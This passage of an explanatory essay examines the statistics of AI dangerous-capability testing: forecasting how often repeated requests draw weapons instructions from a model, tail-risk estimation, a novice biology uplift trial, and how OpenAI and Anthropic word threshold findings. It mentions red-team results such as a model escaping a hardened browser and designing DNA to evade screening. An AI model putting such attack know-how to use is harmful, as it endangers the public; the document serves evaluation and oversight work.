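For example, the highest probability might be one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 requests and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it will fall to two-thirds of its previous value with every further tenfold increase in requests.

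| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

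The method assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, which fails if attackers learn from refusals. It also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data and that the ten highest scores are typical of the extreme requests. Jones and colleagues could check forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase, and they list uncertainty estimates for the forecasts as future work. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in deployment is a millionfold increase, and the forecast then depends mostly on the shape of the line, much as METR's estimates at long time horizons depend on the shape of its curve.

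Another approach is to make the rare event more common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one-thousandth of an event. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answers, leaving an upper limit of 0.6% on the probability. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it will usually underestimate the risk if the original model has a way of causing harm that the unsafe version rarely uses.

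In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) split the search for a rare event into steps. For example, they find the most severe tenth of responses, then search near the prompts that caused them for the most severe tenth of those, and so on. Four such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they studied overlong and repetitive answers, which vary in severity. A behaviour that is either present or absent has no degrees of severity to guide the search.

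Eshra and colleagues also had to define a distribution of prompts, which they built from another model's vocabulary instead of users' requests. The estimates changed considerably with the distribution, and they warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Did AI help novices in the laboratory?

A refusal test can't show whether an AI model's answers would help someone who gets them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this directly. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet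 alone.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues reported no significant difference.

The trial had little chance of finding one. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, to pass the one-sided test that the researchers had chosen. This is the trial's equivalent of Currie's critical level, so the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is larger still. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, approximate calculations with the same test give these figures:

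| True success rate with AI | Compared with 6.6% | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.9 times | 24% |
| 17% | 2.6 times | 59% |
| 21% | 3.2 times | 80% |
| 27% | 4.1 times | 95% |

Hong and colleagues' own figures for the first two rows are somewhat higher, at 36% and 73%, but they describe the trial as underpowered. By the 95% standard used for detection limits, the trial could reliably detect only a fourfold or larger increase. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, they would have needed about 350 people in each group.

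"No significant difference" therefore does not show that there was no uplift, meaning help that makes a dangerous task easier. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. These figures fit well with a posterior that is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If it has that shape, there is about a 13% probability that AI more than doubles success.

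The pooled estimate depends on the assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related. The AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, with a ratio of 0.79, but the statistical model's estimate is 1.32. This is because the AI group did better on most tasks, particularly growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and the model pulls the estimate for the core sequence towards those results. That is reasonable if AI helps in the same way throughout, but less so if it gives good instructions for growing cells and the wrong DNA sequences, as the participants' chat records suggest it often did. Hong and colleagues describe their priors only as "weakly informative", though they published the code.

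Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people were counted at each step and an early lead carries over to later ones.

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that AI models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That fairly describes the best estimate, but the data don't exclude a doubling. The data also don't cover newer models or more skilled users. About 40% of the AI group, for example, never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Hong and colleagues advise against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk.

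### "Cannot rule out" and "does not cross"

Suppose a company decides that a harmful-output rate above 1% would be unacceptable, then gets no harmful outputs in 100 trials. It could truthfully write "we cannot rule out that the model exceeds the threshold", because the upper limit on the rate is 3%. It could also truthfully write "we found no evidence that the model exceeds the threshold". The choice depends on what the company does by default when its test isn't sensitive enough, and on how it weighs missing a real problem against raising a false alarm.

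In May 2025, Anthropic was unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give significant help with weapons, and applied stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) similarly said the company "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI cited expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, but gave no results. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

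Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. By then OpenAI had more specific evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, built a working attack that escaped from a hardened browser, and taken full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Test sensitivity matters much less for a positive finding like this, because one genuine success shows that the model can do the task. OpenAI still had to judge whether these examples amounted to "many" systems.

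Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For CB-1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident either way and treats the model as having the capability. For CB-2, it says the model "does not cross" the threshold, but with some uncertainty.

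| Finding | Evidence disclosed | Known limits of the tests | Judgement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: "cannot rule out" Critical | Recent evaluations, without results | Preliminary | Possible danger is enough for stricter controls |
| OpenAI, September: "meets" Critical | Benchmark scores and working attacks | Possible leaks of benchmark answers, so OpenAI built a newer test | A few systems stand for "many" |
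| Anthropic, September: "does not cross" CB-2 | Expert ratings, a planning exercise and two biological design tests | Experts used an earlier version that may have had worse flaws | Observed weaknesses prevent it from replacing a top expert |

Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biologists gave it a median of 2. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4. If we treat the three chemists as a random sample of such experts, the 95% upper limit on the share who would give a 4 is 63%. If ten experts had been sampled and none gave a 4, the limit would be 26%.

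However, Anthropic's conclusion doesn't depend only on the missing 4s. The testers also saw the model make specific mistakes, such as errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, guessed doses, and overoptimistic plans that it revised only when challenged. These direct observations of weakness are better evidence than the absence of a success.

Some of the other evidence is less reassuring. In the planning exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists on a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists, and Anthropic accepted that the general biologists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. In a test of designing RNA sequences, one of the model's eight attempts beat the best of 57 human participants at prediction. A team that can recognise a good answer can run the model many times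 and keep the best one, so the model's average performance may understate the risk. Anthropic would reply that research on new weapons is hard to check, so a team would have difficulty knowing which answer is best.

Anthropic also reduced the consequences of being wrong. It gave Mythos 5.1 stricter biological safeguards than the weaker Opus 5, even though it placed both below CB-2.

### Why do developers rely on expert judgement?

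Anthropic regards its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. They cover short, well-defined tasks, often chosen to bring out a particular skill, while a weapons programme involves long and uncertain research. They may also miss general improvements that speed up all biological research. Even experienced scientists find it hard to get a model's best performance.

Some of the automated tests have stopped being informative. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's benchmarks on both virus-design planning tasks, and recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of the company's AI research tests. In another test, models try to design DNA that evades DNA sellers' screening. Anthropic doubts that success on this test means the design would work, because the automatic grader can pass designs that would fail and reject ones that might succeed, and it plans to retire the test.

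These are good reasons to consult experts, but relying on them makes the conclusion harder for outsiders to check. Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least one "notable capability" benchmark on each of the two automated tests for CB-2, and Anthropic still placed it below the threshold. Since the company says good scores on these tests are not enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold, only the experts' assessments could have shown it. Another group of experts might have reached a different conclusion, given how far apart the chemists' scores of 3 and 0 were.

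Developers also have to be as critical of reassuring results as of worrying ones. On a test of how well models can run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result "inconclusive" because scores were near the test's maximum and the test used simulated people. Both objections are fair, but the use of simulated people would have made a low score just as unreliable.

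### Do developers publish enough to judge?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmark tests, has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's purpose, its construction, how testers prompted the model, the model's results, human results for comparison, and the interpretation. Several criteria apply directly to negative findings. Under these, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how uncertain the scores are, how many times they ran the test, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong.

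Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They combined some criteria that are alternatives to each other, leaving 23. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers prompted the model, and stating what would falsify the conclusion.

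Google gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no labelled intervals. No report met more than about half of the criteria for any single test. Because the companies left out different things, they could improve simply by copying one another.

An omission can hide a real change in capability. On a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When the test's developers later used a harder version, which requires a model to find all the correct choices, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but the developers had not yet published their recommended one, so readers could not have known that the easier version might be too insensitive to show a difference.

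The three reports came out before the standard did, so the companies were not ignoring it. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so typical reporting was probably worse. Deciding whether a report meets a criterion takes some judgement. Two analysts usually assessed each test separately, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. McCaslin had helped to write the standard.

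The first version of STREAM doesn't cover expert red-teaming (attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) or trials with human participants. A company could therefore meet every criterion for its benchmarks and still tell readers little about the expert judgements behind a finding like Anthropic's on CB-2.
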